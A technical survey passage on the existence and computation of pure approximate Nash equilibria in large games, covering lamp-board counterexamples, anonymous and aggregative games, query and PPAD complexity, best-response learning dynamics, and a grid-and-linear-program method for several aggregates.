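A square board has $k = n/2$ rows and $k$ columns of lamps, some on and some off. Each row and each column has a player with a switch that reverses every lamp in it. A row player's payoff is the number of lamps on in their row minus the number off, multiplied by $20/\sqrt{k}$ and cut off at 1 and $-1$. A column player's payoff is the number off in their column minus the number on, scaled and cut off in the same way. Each lamp is thus a game of matching pennies between its row player, who wants it on, and its column player, who wants it off, and each player must make the same choice in all $k$ of their games.

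A column player's switch changes only one lamp in each row, so using it changes a row player's payoff by at most $40/\sqrt{k}$, which is less than $60/\sqrt{n}$. With a million players, $\delta$ is below 0.06.

The board needs a starting pattern that the row players cannot balance. Azrieli and Shmaya set the lamps at random. For any one setting of the row switches, a given column has about a 4% chance of being nearly balanced, meaning that its numbers of lit and unlit lamps differ by at most $\sqrt{k}/20$. The chance that at least two thirds of the columns are nearly balanced is less than $2^{-k}$. Since there are only $2^k$ settings of the row switches, some starting pattern leaves more than a third of the columns unbalanced under all of them.

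Suppose now that every column player is within $\tfrac13$ of a best response. Using the switch reverses the sign of a player's payoff, so none of them can be getting less than $-\tfrac16$. In an unbalanced column the payoff is either 1 or $-1$, and it must therefore be 1. The column players' total payoff is then more than

$$\frac{k}{3}\cdot 1 - \frac{2k}{3}\cdot\frac16 = \frac{2k}{9}.$$

Each lamp that helps its column player hurts its row player equally, so before the cut-off the row players together lose at least as much. At least one row player therefore gets less than $-\tfrac16$ and could gain more than $\tfrac13$ by using their switch.

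The game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which every player tosses a fair coin and has an expected payoff of zero. But a row of $k$ random lamps typically has a surplus of about $\sqrt{k}$ in one direction or the other, twenty times the surplus needed to reach the cut-off. After the coins land, about 96% of the players get 1 or $-1$, and those who get $-1$ could gain 2 by switching. Individual effects of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ are just large enough for these fluctuations to matter.

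Every player in this game counts the same switches with a different pattern of plus and minus signs, so the obvious aggregate lists $n$ separate totals. The theorem of Liu, Oudjane and Wan implies that a much shorter list of this kind would not work. When the aggregate is a weighted average with $d$ components, the theorem gives a pure $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 2L(\sqrt{d}+1)\gamma$. If $L\gamma$ were of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $d$ grew more slowly than $n$, this $\varepsilon$ would shrink to zero, and for large $n$ the game would have a pure $\tfrac13$-equilibrium, which it does not.

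The bounds on $\delta$ in the theorem and the counterexample shrink at the same rate as $n$ grows, apart from a logarithmic factor, but their constants differ greatly. With a million players and $\varepsilon = \tfrac13$, the theorem requires $\delta$ below about 0.00003, while the counterexample has a $\delta$ of up to 0.06. Between these two values, which differ by a factor of about 2,000, neither result determines whether a pure equilibrium must exist.

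The theorem also assumes a limited number of actions. Azrieli and Shmaya give each player a separate coin for each of their $n/2$ opponents. An action sets all of a player's coins at once, so each player has $2^{n/2}$ actions. This game has $\delta = 1/n$ but no pure $\tfrac18$-equilibrium. With this many actions, the trivial condition is the best possible up to a constant.

Games without pure approximate equilibria are nevertheless rare among many-player games with random payoffs. Pradelski and Tarbush (2025), in *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria*, draw every payoff independently from the same continuous distribution and let the number of players grow. The probability that an exact pure equilibrium exists tends to $1 - 1/e$, about 0.63, while the probability that a pure $\varepsilon$-equilibrium exists tends to 1 for any $\varepsilon > 0$.

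The expected number of equilibria explains the difference. With two actions, a player is content with a random profile half of the time, so each of the $2^n$ profiles is an equilibrium with probability $2^{-n}$, and the expected number of equilibria is one. If payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1 and players tolerate a loss of 0.1, each is content with probability 0.595. The expected number of approximate equilibria is then $1.19^n$, or about 36 million with a hundred players.

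Influence in these random games is large, since when one player changes action, everyone receives an unrelated payoff. The result therefore neither follows from Azrieli and Shmaya's theorem nor implies it. The result also requires that players' interests not be too opposed. In random zero-sum games where players have enough actions, Pradelski and Tarbush find that the probability of a pure $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with $\varepsilon < \tfrac12$ tends to zero. The board of lamps is also a game of pure conflict, at least before the cut-off.

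### What a common aggregate buys

Azrieli and Shmaya prove that every anonymous game has a pure $2m\delta$-equilibrium, whatever the number of players, so $\delta = \varepsilon/2m$ is enough for a pure $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou had proved a bound proportional to $m^2\delta$ and conjectured that $m^2$ could be replaced by $m$.

As in Rashid's proof, the Shapley–Folkman lemma leaves at most $m-1$ players mixing between actions. Assigning each of them one of those actions changes anyone's payoff from a given action by at most $m\delta$, so the difference between the payoffs from two actions changes by at most $2m\delta$.

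The table compares the guarantees for 10,000 players with two actions, when $\delta = L\gamma = 1/n$. SummNash can get as close to the last value as desired.

| Game and method | General guarantee | Value of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz game, everyone responds to an arbitrary profile | $2n\delta$ | 2 |
| Lipschitz game, random draw from a mixed equilibrium | $\delta\sqrt{8n\log(2mn)}$ | 0.092 |
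| Anonymous game, rounding | $2m\delta$ | 0.0004 |
| One aggregate, SummNash | $3L\gamma$ | 0.0003 |

Individual influence is the same in all four rows. A common aggregate helps because a profile then has to match only a few target numbers, and deliberately chosen actions can match them almost exactly. Without one, each player's payoff depends on a different feature of the profile. Azrieli and Shmaya's proof uses random draws to nearly match thousands of such features at once, which leaves an error of about $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$.

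Payoffs in an anonymous game can also have large jumps, as in majority voting. *The Lipschitz Constant of Perturbed Anonymous Games* (Peretz, Schreiber and Schulte-Geers, 2020) smooths such games by having each player act at random with a small probability $\tau$. Nobody can then be sure of being exactly at the threshold, so expected payoffs change less when one player switches. The $2m\delta$ bound applies to the smoothed game, and an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of that game is an $(\varepsilon + \tau)$-equilibrium of the original.

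### A restaurant that random play misses

Anonymity guarantees that a good pure profile exists, but players who randomise may still be unlikely to find it. In Azrieli and Shmaya's example, townspeople choose between eating at home and eating at the town's only restaurant, which they like populated but not crowded.

In a town of 2,000,001 people, each person chooses between eating at home and going to a very large restaurant. Going out has a payoff of 1 if the number of other people there is within 477 of a million. For each person beyond that range in either direction, the payoff falls by $\delta = 0.01$ until it reaches zero. Eating at home has a fixed payoff equal to the average payoff from going out when everyone else decides by tossing a fair coin, which is about 0.54. Everyone tossing a fair coin is therefore an exact mixed equilibrium.

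The number of diners then has a standard deviation of about 707. On roughly half of all evenings it falls in the comfortable range, and each of the million people at home could have gained 0.46 by going out. On most other evenings it is so far outside the range that the diners get nothing and could each have gained 0.54 by staying in. The result is a $\tfrac14$-equilibrium only if the restaurant's payoff is within 0.25 of the payoff at home. For this, the number of diners must fall in one of two bands, each about 50 wide, which happens on about 4% of evenings. It happens less often in larger towns with the same $\delta$.

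Yet there is an exact pure equilibrium. If 1,000,523 people go out, each of them gets 0.55 and would get 0.54 at home. Someone at home who joined them would also get 0.54, very slightly less than by staying home. The theorem for anonymous games guarantees a pure 0.04-equilibrium here, but counting people out one by one finds this exact one.

Kalai's result does not apply because the payoff, as a function of the share of people dining out, has a slope of about 20,000, and for a fixed $\delta$ this slope grows with the town's population. The share rarely strays from one half by more than a tenth of a percentage point, but that is 2,000 people, and an extra hundred diners are enough to ruin the evening.

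### How many payoffs an algorithm must look up

Azrieli and Shmaya's proof, like Rashid's, starts from a mixed equilibrium and so gives no practical way to find a pure one. Computer scientists measure the difficulty of finding a pure equilibrium by how many payoffs an algorithm has to look up or by how long it has to compute.

A general Lipschitz game has no short description, so an algorithm has to learn about it by choosing profiles and asking what everyone would receive. Goldberg and Katzman (2021), in *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games*, proved that with two actions, even a randomised algorithm needs at least

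$$\delta^2\, 2^{\Omega(n\delta/\varepsilon)}$$

such queries to find a pure $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, when $\varepsilon$ is below some constant and $\delta$ is small enough for the existence theorem to apply. The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". If $\delta$ is as large as the theorem allows, the exponent grows almost as fast as $\sqrt{n}$.

The proof turns a game with large influence into one with small influence. It replaces each player with a crowd of $\ell$ copies, who play against the average behaviour of the other crowds, so one copy can change another's payoff by at most $1/\ell$. A pure approximate equilibrium of the crowd game gives a mixed approximate equilibrium of the original, because the share of a crowd that plays each action serves as the probability of that action, as in Schmeidler's version of matching pennies. Yakov Babichenko had already shown that finding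 such mixed equilibria in general games takes exponentially many queries, so a quick method for Lipschitz games would contradict his result.

The lower bound is on the number of queries, so it requires no assumption about computational hardness and holds even with unlimited computing power. It applies only to algorithms that treat the game as a black box. Checking a proposed profile takes at most $mn$ queries.

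The bound is also uninformative when $\varepsilon$ is comparable to $n\delta$. Goldberg and Katzman leave open how many queries are needed to find a pure equilibrium in that range, though the trivial method works above $2n\delta$. For mixed equilibria, Goldberg, Francisco Marmolejo Cossío and Steven Wu had earlier found a randomised algorithm for games with two actions and $\delta = 1/n$. It finds a $(\tfrac18 + \alpha)$-equilibrium for any $\alpha > 0$, using a number of queries that grows logarithmically with $n$.

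### Games with short descriptions

When a game does have a short description, an algorithm can read all of it, and computing time is the main concern. NP-completeness, the usual evidence that a problem is hard, does not suit problems that always have an easily checked solution. If finding such a solution were NP-hard, then NP would equal co-NP, which few theorists believe. For equilibrium problems, theorists instead use a class called PPAD.

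PPAD is defined by a problem called End-of-Line. Points are joined by arrows into separate paths and loops, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. Given the start of one path, the task is to find any other endpoint of any path. Another endpoint must exist because the path has to stop somewhere. But there may be $2^{100}$ points, described only by a pair of small circuits that compute the next and previous point. Following the arrows could take longer than the age of the universe, and no known method is always fast. A problem is in PPAD if a fast method for End-of-Line would solve it quickly, and it is PPAD-complete if a fast method for it would also solve End-of-Line quickly.

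Goldberg and Katzman (2022), in *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games*, study polymatrix games, in which a player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each other player. The board of lamps would be a polymatrix game if it had no cut-off. For any fixed number of actions, there is a constant $\varepsilon$ such that finding a pure $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is PPAD-complete when $\delta$ shrinks like any power of $n$ between $n^{-2/3}$ and $n^{-1}$, such as $n^{-3/4}$. Azrieli and Shmaya's theorem guarantees that such an equilibrium exists once $n$ is large.

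The proof that the problem is hard also uses crowds. Aviad Rubinstein had shown that finding approximate mixed equilibria of polymatrix games is PPAD-complete, and the crowd version of a polymatrix game is another polymatrix game with more players, each of whom has less influence.

The proof that the problem is no harder than PPAD turns a mixed equilibrium into a pure one without random draws. When each player has two actions, the method fixes players' actions one at a time and tracks how much each player would gain or lose by switching. At each step it picks the action that keeps the sum of the squares of these amounts from growing much, counting only players who have been close to indifferent. At the end, only a few players can gain much by switching, and those few switch together.

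The result is a pure equilibrium with $\varepsilon = \delta\sqrt[3]{70n^2}$. With 10,000 players and $\delta = 1/n$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.19. The existence theorem gives 0.092, so avoiding randomness roughly doubles the guaranteed error.

Approximate equilibria are much easier to find in anonymous games with small influence. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou compute a pure one in polynomial time, with an error proportional to $\delta$ for a fixed number of actions. Goldberg and Stefano Turchetta showed that with two actions, finding a $3\delta$-equilibrium takes only about $n\log n$ payoff queries.

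Anonymity helps less in computing equilibria when one player can change others' payoffs by a large amount. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (Zhengyang Liu, 2026) studies mixed equilibria of anonymous games with no bound on $\delta$. For a fixed number of actions, earlier algorithms reach an error of $n^{-a}$ in polynomial time for any $a$ below 1. Liu shows that, under an unproved hypothesis about End-of-Line, reaching an error of $1/n$ takes more than polynomial time, roughly $n^{\log n}$, with as few as three actions.

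In such a game, the distribution of the counts can contain more information about individual players than the average count does. Suppose two opponents each take action A with probability 1/2. The expected number taking A is one, the same as when one opponent always takes A and the other never does. But a payoff of 1 when both take A, and 0 otherwise, averages 1/4 in the first case and 0 in the second. Liu uses payoffs of this sort to encode hard problems in anonymous games. When payoffs are smooth and influence is small, such differences hardly affect expected payoffs.

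### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

These results rest on different assumptions. One of the best-known assumptions in the field, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 by finding faster algorithms.

Goldberg and Katzman's query bound is unaffected, because it relies on no such assumption. Neither does their PPAD-completeness theorem, which only shows that two problems are about equally hard. Concluding that no polynomial-time algorithm finds these equilibria requires assuming that none solves End-of-Line. This assumption is still plausible, because the new algorithms for 3-SAT are faster than exponential but far from polynomial. It also has support from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several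 proofs that PPAD is hard if certain problems used in encryption are.

Liu's bound is less secure because it assumes ETH-for-PPAD, the hypothesis that End-of-Line takes time exponential in the length of its description, up to polylogarithmic factors in the exponent. Rubinstein used the same hypothesis to prove a lower bound for two-player games, and *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) extends that bound.

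ETH-for-PPAD is a separate hypothesis from ETH, but the two are related because a faster algorithm for 3-SAT would also speed up End-of-Line. A solution to End-of-Line is a point that passes a quick test, and a 3-SAT formula about as large as the instance's circuits can express that test.

The speed-up so far seems too small to matter here. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the new running times are no longer subexponential in $n$ when a formula has about $n \log n$ variables. They therefore reduce the exponent by at most about a logarithmic factor, and ETH-for-PPAD allows for losses of that size. A 3-SAT algorithm that reduced the exponent by more than every power of the logarithm would refute the hypothesis and remove the support for Liu's bound at $1/n$. The PPAD-completeness of pure equilibria in Lipschitz games would still hold.

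## 2013 to 2025: reaching approximate equilibrium by repeated adjustment

In most of the methods so far, an algorithm finds a good profile and someone then has to tell the players what to do. Players might also reach such a profile without help, by repeatedly adjusting their own behaviour. But they can overshoot, as when all hundred drivers took the same road. Whether they settle down depends on how far they move at each step, how many move at once, and in what order.

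### Moving a little way each time

Kearns and Mansour gave a learning rule, SummLearn, in the same 2002 paper as SummNash. It covers games with two actions and a linear aggregate, $S(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and the weight $w_i$ is player $i$'s influence. Player $i$ chooses action 1 with probability $p_i$. In each round all players hear the expected aggregate, $\mu = \sum_i w_i p_i$, and work out which action $b_i$ would pay best if the aggregate were exactly $\mu$. They then shift a fraction $\beta$ of their strategy towards that action:

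$$p_i' = (1-\beta)\,p_i + \beta\, b_i.$$

Multiplying by $w_i$ and adding over all players gives the change in the mean,

$$\mu' - \mu = \beta\,\big(V(\mu) - \mu\big),$$

where $V(\mu)$ is, as in SummNash, the aggregate that would result if everyone responded fully to $\mu$. The derivation works only if the aggregate is linear and all players use the same $\beta$.

The mean therefore rises where the graph of $V$ is above the diagonal and falls where it is below. It moves toward crossings where $V$ passes from above the diagonal to below it, reading left to right, which are the ones SummNash searches for. It moves away from crossings where $V$ passes from below to above. For example, conformists who start near an even split move away from it until they all agree.

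On the two roads, $V$ drops from 1 to 0 where the share on road A is one third. The table shows what happens for three values of $\beta$ when all hundred drivers start on A.

| Step size $\beta$ | Rounds until the expected share on A drops below 1/3 | Range of the expected share after that | Largest difference between the two travel times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.20 |
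| 0.01 | 110 | 0.33 to 0.34 | 0.02 |

With $\beta = 1$, the rule is the simultaneous response that made the drivers swing from one road to the other. With a smaller step, the drivers still swing, but the mean can move by at most $\beta$ in a round, so it cannot get far past the crossing before they find out and turn back. But a step a tenth as large takes about ten times as many rounds.

### How many rounds SummLearn needs

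For the general proof, Kearns and Mansour reuse SummNash's intervals of width $\alpha$ and let players round the announced mean down to the start of its interval. They also require $\beta < \alpha$, so the mean can never skip an interval.

While the mean stays in one interval, the players' target actions do not change. Each player's distance from their target is multiplied by $1-\beta$ each round, so after $(1/\beta)\ln(1/\delta)$ rounds every player is within $\delta$ of an action that is best for that interval. If the mean never returns to an interval it has left, it visits at most $1/\alpha$ intervals, which bounds the total time.

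If the mean does return, $V$ must push it up in one interval and down in the next, and it stays in those two intervals from then on. Players who prefer the same action in both intervals keep moving towards that action. The others are nearly indifferent, like the players whom SummNash switches one by one, so they lose little whichever action they choose.

With $\beta = \alpha/2$, the bound is about $(2/\alpha^2)\ln(1/\delta)$ rounds. That is 460 rounds for $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$ and 92,000 for $\alpha = \delta = 0.01$, whether there are a hundred players or a million. From then on, the players are always within a constant multiple of

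$$\psi + L\gamma + L\delta + L\alpha$$

of equilibrium. The last two terms are under the players' control, while $\psi$ and $L\gamma$ depend on the game.

Under the printed stopping rule, players stop once nobody's probability changes by more than $\delta$ in a round. This is a slip, because a change is only $\beta$ times the remaining distance and, with the paper's constants, $\beta$ is smaller than $\delta$, so the players would stop after the first round. The proof requires them to continue until the changes are below $\beta\delta$. Kearns and Mansour also analyse players who never stop. The mean can then stay for a very long time where $V$ is close to the diagonal, but the players are close to equilibrium for most of that time. The number of rounds in which they are not close to equilibrium has a bound of the same order as before.

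### The cost of responding to a mean

The term $\psi$ arises because players respond to the expected aggregate, while the actual aggregate varies around it. Kearns and Mansour give $\psi = O(L\log n/\sqrt{n})$ when every player's influence is of order $1/n$.

A short calculation removes the logarithm. If the aggregate is the average of $n$ independent choices, its standard deviation is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. The expected payoff from an action therefore differs from its payoff at the mean aggregate by at most $L/(2\sqrt{n})$. Comparing two actions doubles this bound to $L/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 players and $L = 1$, the bound is 0.01, a hundred times the 0.0001 that a player loses by ignoring their own influence.

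This error can disappear as play settles. At a horizontal crossing, every player ends up choosing one action almost every time, so the aggregate hardly varies. At a vertical crossing, like the one with the two roads, many players keep randomising and the error remains.

SummLearn also assumes that somebody knows the players' probabilities and can announce their mean. A traffic report can only give the share of drivers who actually took each road. Kearns and Mansour expected similar results if that share were announced instead, because it is close to the mean in a large population.

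### One player at a time

Players who never randomise can still take small steps as a group if only one of them moves at a time. Babichenko (2013), in *Best-reply dynamics in large binary-choice anonymous games*, studied players who have two actions and little influence on each other. ("Best reply" means best response.) The dynamic is random, but the players always use definite actions. With $n$ players, it reaches an approximate equilibrium in at most $cn\log n$ steps, and in the long run the players are at an approximate equilibrium for at least a fraction $1 - e^{-c'n}$ of the time, where $c$ and $c'$ are positive constants. If $c'$ were 0.01, a thousand players would in the long run be away from approximate equilibrium less than once in 20,000 steps on average.

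Babichenko extended both results to aggregative games in *Fast convergence of best-reply dynamics in aggregative games* (2018). *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* restates the theorem for continuous choices: for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some best-reply dynamic reaches an $O(L\varepsilon)$-Nash equilibrium in $O(n\log n/\varepsilon^2)$ steps.

The simplest process of this kind shows where such rates come from. Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong (2024), in *Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games*, define best-response dynamics as a process that repeatedly picks a player uniformly at random and lets that player switch to a best response to the others' current actions. Suppose that the aggregate is the share of players on action 1, and that the chosen player responds to its current value $s$, ignoring their own effect on it. Player $i$ gets the turn with probability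 $1/n$ and then changes the share by $(b_i - x_i)/n$, so the expected change is

$$\sum_i \frac1n\cdot\frac{b_i - x_i}{n} = \frac{1}{n}\big(V(s) - s\big).$$

This is the SummLearn equation with $\beta = 1/n$. Letting one player move at a time has the same average effect as having every player take a very small step, and $n$ turns have roughly the same effect as one full round.

If the aggregate stays within $r$ of its final value over a stretch of turns long enough for everyone to have moved, then each player's current action was an exact aggregative best response to some value within $r$ of the present one. By Lemmas 2 and 3, the profile is then a $(2Lr + L\gamma)$-Nash equilibrium. The players can therefore stay away from approximate equilibrium only if the aggregate keeps moving, and a single number cannot do so for long. Its average direction depends only on its current value, so it cannot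 keep rising through a value and later keep falling through it. Random variation can move it against its average direction, but over $n\log n$ turns the random part of its movement is only of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, by the same kind of concentration inequality that Azrieli and Shmaya used.

The factor $\log n$ comes from waiting for every player to get a turn. With 10,000 players, about 37% have not moved after 10,000 random turns, and it takes about 98,000 turns on average for all of them to move. This wait is unavoidable if every player starts with an action that is clearly worse than the other one whatever the aggregate, because the profile is then not an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium until all of them have moved. Babichenko proves that the quasi-linear bound, meaning $n$ times logarithmic factors, is tight. The looser definition of approximate equilibrium, which allows some exceptions,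 would shorten the wait considerably in this example, since 99% of the players have moved after about 46,000 turns.

High accuracy takes many iterations. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm for a class of games, including congestion games, that reaches an error of order $1/n$ in $O(n^3)$ iterations. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/n$ in Babichenko's bound gives $n^3\log n$, which is larger only by a factor of $\log n$, although the work per iteration may differ.

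If $k$ players respond at once to the same value, where $k$ can be anything from 1 to $n$, they can change the aggregate by up to $k\gamma$ before anyone reacts. If ten of the hundred drivers choose at a time, the share on A can overshoot by up to ten percentage points. The Dallas traffic modellers reduced $k$ when they re-routed a smaller percentage of trips.

### A queue that never settles

Moving one at a time is not enough if the players move in an unlucky order. Suppose 50 conformists, who want to be in the majority, and 51 contrarians, who want to be in the minority, each choose action 1 or action 0. Their payoffs are those used earlier for the two types, so $L = 1$ and $\gamma = 1/101$. The players move one by one in a fixed order, all the conformists first and then all the contrarians, and each plays an exact best response to the current share.

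| After this group has moved | Players on action 1 |
|---|---|
| Start | 101 |
| Contrarians | 50 |
| Conformists | 0 |
| Contrarians | 51 |
| Conformists | 101 |

The pattern then repeats forever. Twice in each cycle, just after the contrarians have moved, the group is within about 0.02 of equilibrium. But the conformists are then in the minority by one player, and the first to switch makes switching more attractive for the next. When everyone is on action 1, each contrarian could gain about 0.99 by switching.

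Random turns break the pattern because they mix the order in which conformists and contrarians move, so their moves largely cancel out. $V$ is 51/101 when the share on action 1 is below one half and 50/101 when it is above, so the share drifts towards one half from either side. In the long run, its root-mean-square distance from one half is at most $1/\sqrt{2n}$, which is 0.07 for 101 players and 0.007 for 10,100. When the share is this close to one half, nobody can gain much by switching.

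The order in which players move also matters in games where a single player can have a large influence. *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (2021) shows that in large games with random payoffs, best responses almost never lead to a pure equilibrium when players take turns in a fixed cyclic order, but almost always do, if one exists, when the order is random. Collevecchio and colleagues prove a related result for two-action games in which payoffs can tie. With high probability, players moving in random order reach a pure equilibrium before they reach a trap, which is a set of profiles that contains no equilibrium and that the players cannot leave.

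### Where adjustment is slow or fails

The argument for a single number relies on that number eventually having to retrace its path. It does not extend to several numbers, which can keep circling without retracing theirs, so small influence and smooth payoffs may not be enough for fast convergence. Arieli and Young (2016), in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, study large populations whose members revise their choices one at a time, at random moments. When revising, a member compares their payoff with that of one randomly chosen alternative and switches if the gain exceeds a random switching cost.

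Arieli and Young construct a game with three populations and only eight actions in total. The time to get near equilibrium in this game grows exponentially with the size of the populations, even though its equilibria are trivial to compute and some sequence of improving switches leads to one from every state. In the limit of infinitely large populations, the process can settle in a region that contains no equilibrium. A finite population eventually leaves that region, but only through a run of chance moves that becomes exponentially less likely as the population grows.

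Disturbances that affect many players at once can help the players reach approximate equilibrium. If a communications breakdown sometimes keeps a whole group from switching while others carry on, the time to get near equilibrium stays below a fixed bound however large the populations are. Arieli and Young judge convergence by behaviour over long periods, so they allow brief departures from equilibrium. They also allow a small fraction of players to be far from a best response.

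In some games, play converges without any bound on influence. In *Better-reply dynamics and global convergence to Nash equilibrium in aggregative games* (Dindoš and Mezzetti, 2006), players move towards any better reply, not necessarily the best one. Play converges to an exact equilibrium if, near the stable equilibria, a rise in the others' actions either makes every player want to do more or makes every player want to do less. The queue of conformists and contrarians has both kinds of player, so it does not meet this condition.

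In some games, players can reach equilibrium even when they all respond at once. In *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games* (2009), all players explore for a while and then switch together to the action that seemed best. They learn to play an equilibrium if every sequence of approximate best replies eventually stops changing. This condition holds when one action is clearly best whatever the others do, as when people decide whether to contribute to a common project. It does not hold in the example of the two roads.

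### Players who remember only totals

In all these rules, players react to the latest state of play. In fictitious play, they instead keep a running average of what each opponent has done and choose a best response to those averages. In *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games*, Kara and Başar (2025) let players track only how many others took each action and how often each combination of counts occurred. With five players and three actions, this cuts a player's payoff table from 243 entries to 45.

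In a game that is both anonymous and polymatrix, players who remember only how many opponents chose each action in each round make exactly the same choices as players who remember what each opponent did. This is because the expected payoff from an action is a sum over past rounds and over opponents, and adding up the opponents first gives the same total. Both kinds of players therefore converge in the same games, including potential games, where a single function rises with every improving switch, and games in which the players' payoffs add up to zero.

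In other anonymous games, the two kinds of memory can lead to different predictions. Suppose two opponents both took action A on half of the days and both took B on the rest. A player who tracks them separately and treats them as independent expects both to take A a quarter of the time, while a player who tracks the counts expects it half the time. The second prediction matches past play in this example, but Kara and Başar leave open whether tracking the counts can produce convergence where ordinary fictitious play fails.

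The long-run frequency of each player's actions converges, but play on individual days can still be very bad. The two roads form an anonymous polymatrix potential game, so the theorem applies. If all hundred drivers start on the same road, they share the same memories and keep making the same choice. They all take A on about 33% of days and B on the others. Each driver's frequencies approach those of a mixed equilibrium, yet the average trip takes 1.33, twice as long as with a 33 to 67 split. The remembered averages change less each day, but the drivers still all switch roads together. SummLearn avoids this because it limits how much the strategies themselves change and the players randomise independently.

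Kara and Başar also cover players who do not know their payoffs and must estimate them by trial. All players occasionally experiment at the same time, and play approaches a neighbourhood of equilibrium whose size depends on how often they experiment. In a simulation of rock, paper, scissors with four players and noisy payoffs, players who tracked counts learned faster than those who tracked each opponent and those who tracked only their own payoffs. The theorem does not require small influence, but unlike Babichenko's it gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

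## 2014 to 2026: several aggregates and players with private preferences

With several aggregates, SummNash's walk can go around its target instead of passing close to it. Suppose a hundred drivers choose among three roads. A trip on A or B takes a time equal to the share of drivers on that road. C is longer, so a trip on it takes 0.05 more than its share. With 35 drivers on A, 35 on B and 30 on C, every trip takes 0.35 and nobody can gain by switching.

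Drivers who respond to the same forecast and break ties the same way all take the same road. If SummNash moved from the profile with everyone on A to the one with everyone on B, nobody would ever be on C. Halfway between the two profiles, trips on A and B would take 0.50, while a driver who switched to C would take only 0.06.

Cummings and colleagues replaced the walk with a search over all combinations of values the aggregates can take. Their method needs each aggregate to be a sum of separate contributions from the players, whereas SummNash works for any single aggregate with small influence. They set $L = 1$, and the formulas below use the same value.

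### A grid of forecasts and a linear program

1. Lay a grid of width $\alpha$ over the possible values of the $d$ aggregates.
2. At each grid point $\hat{s}$, list every player's $\xi$-aggregative best responses to $\hat{s}$, for a tolerance $\xi$ explained below.
3. Look for mixed strategies that use only listed actions and have an expected aggregate within $\alpha$ of $\hat{s}$ in every component.
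4. If such strategies exist, draw one definite action for each player from them.

Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that player $i$ takes action $j$, and $c_{ij}^k$ the amount that this action contributes to component $k$. The third step looks for probabilities that satisfy

$$\hat{s}_k - \alpha \;\le\; \sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}^k\, p_{ij} \;\le\; \hat{s}_k + \alpha \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where each player's probabilities add up to one and $p_{ij} = 0$ for any action that is not on the player's list. Once $\hat{s}$ is fixed, the lists are fixed too, and all the conditions are linear in the probabilities. This makes the search a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time even with many players.

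The program must allow approximate best responses, because the grid may miss the point at which players are indifferent. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ in the three-road example. At the grid point where each road has a share of 0.3, trips appear to take 0.30 on A and B and 0.35 on C, so exact responders avoid C. The shares on A and B would then have to add up to one, but neither may exceed 0.4. Every other grid point fails in a similar way. With a tolerance of 0.05, players may also choose C, and the equilibrium split of 35, 35 and 30 satisfies the program.

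The tolerance $\xi$ must be large enough for the program to have a solution at some grid point. Azrieli and Shmaya's theorem guarantees a pure $\zeta$-Nash equilibrium with $\zeta = \gamma\sqrt{8n\log(2mn)}$. By Lemma 1, each action in it is a $(\zeta + \gamma)$-aggregative best response to the aggregate it produces. That aggregate lies within $\alpha$ of some grid point, so by Lemma 3 each action is a $(\zeta + \gamma + 2\alpha)$-aggregative best response to the grid point. Setting $\xi = \zeta + \gamma + 2\alpha$ therefore ensures that the program has a solution at that grid point.

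When several grid points succeed, Cummings and colleagues let the algorithm choose among them to minimise any cost that is a sum over the players' actions, such as the number of drivers who pass a school.

### Following the error to the end

The solution of the program is a mixed profile, which may be a poor one because the actual aggregate varies around its expected value. Drawing definite actions avoids this difficulty. Each draw changes a component by at most $\gamma$, so by McDiarmid's inequality the aggregate of the drawn profile $x$ is, with probability at least $1 - \beta$, within

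$$E = \gamma\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\,\ln\frac{2d+2}{\beta}}$$

of its expected value in every component. The expected value was within $\alpha$ of $\hat{s}$, which makes $\hat{s}$ a forecast of $S(x)$ with an error of at most $\alpha + E$. Lemma 3 adds twice this error to $\xi$, and Lemma 2 adds $\gamma$ for the players' own influence:

$$\varepsilon = \xi + 2(\alpha + E) + \gamma = \zeta + 4\alpha + 2\gamma + 2E.$$

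The printed theorem omits $\zeta$, but the proof includes it. The table gives each contribution for 10,000 players with two actions and two aggregates, when $\gamma = 1/n$, $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.01$.

| Source of error | Lemma | Term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium that makes the program solvable | | $\zeta$ | 0.0921 |
| Treating its actions as responses to the aggregate | 1 | $\gamma$ | 0.0001 |
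| Moving from its aggregate to a grid point | 3 | $2\alpha$ | 0.0020 |
| Moving from the grid point to the expected aggregate | 3 | $2\alpha$ | 0.0020 |
| Drawing definite actions | 3 | $2E$ | 0.0358 |
| Own influence | 2 | $\gamma$ | 0.0001 |
| Total | | $\varepsilon$ | 0.1321 |

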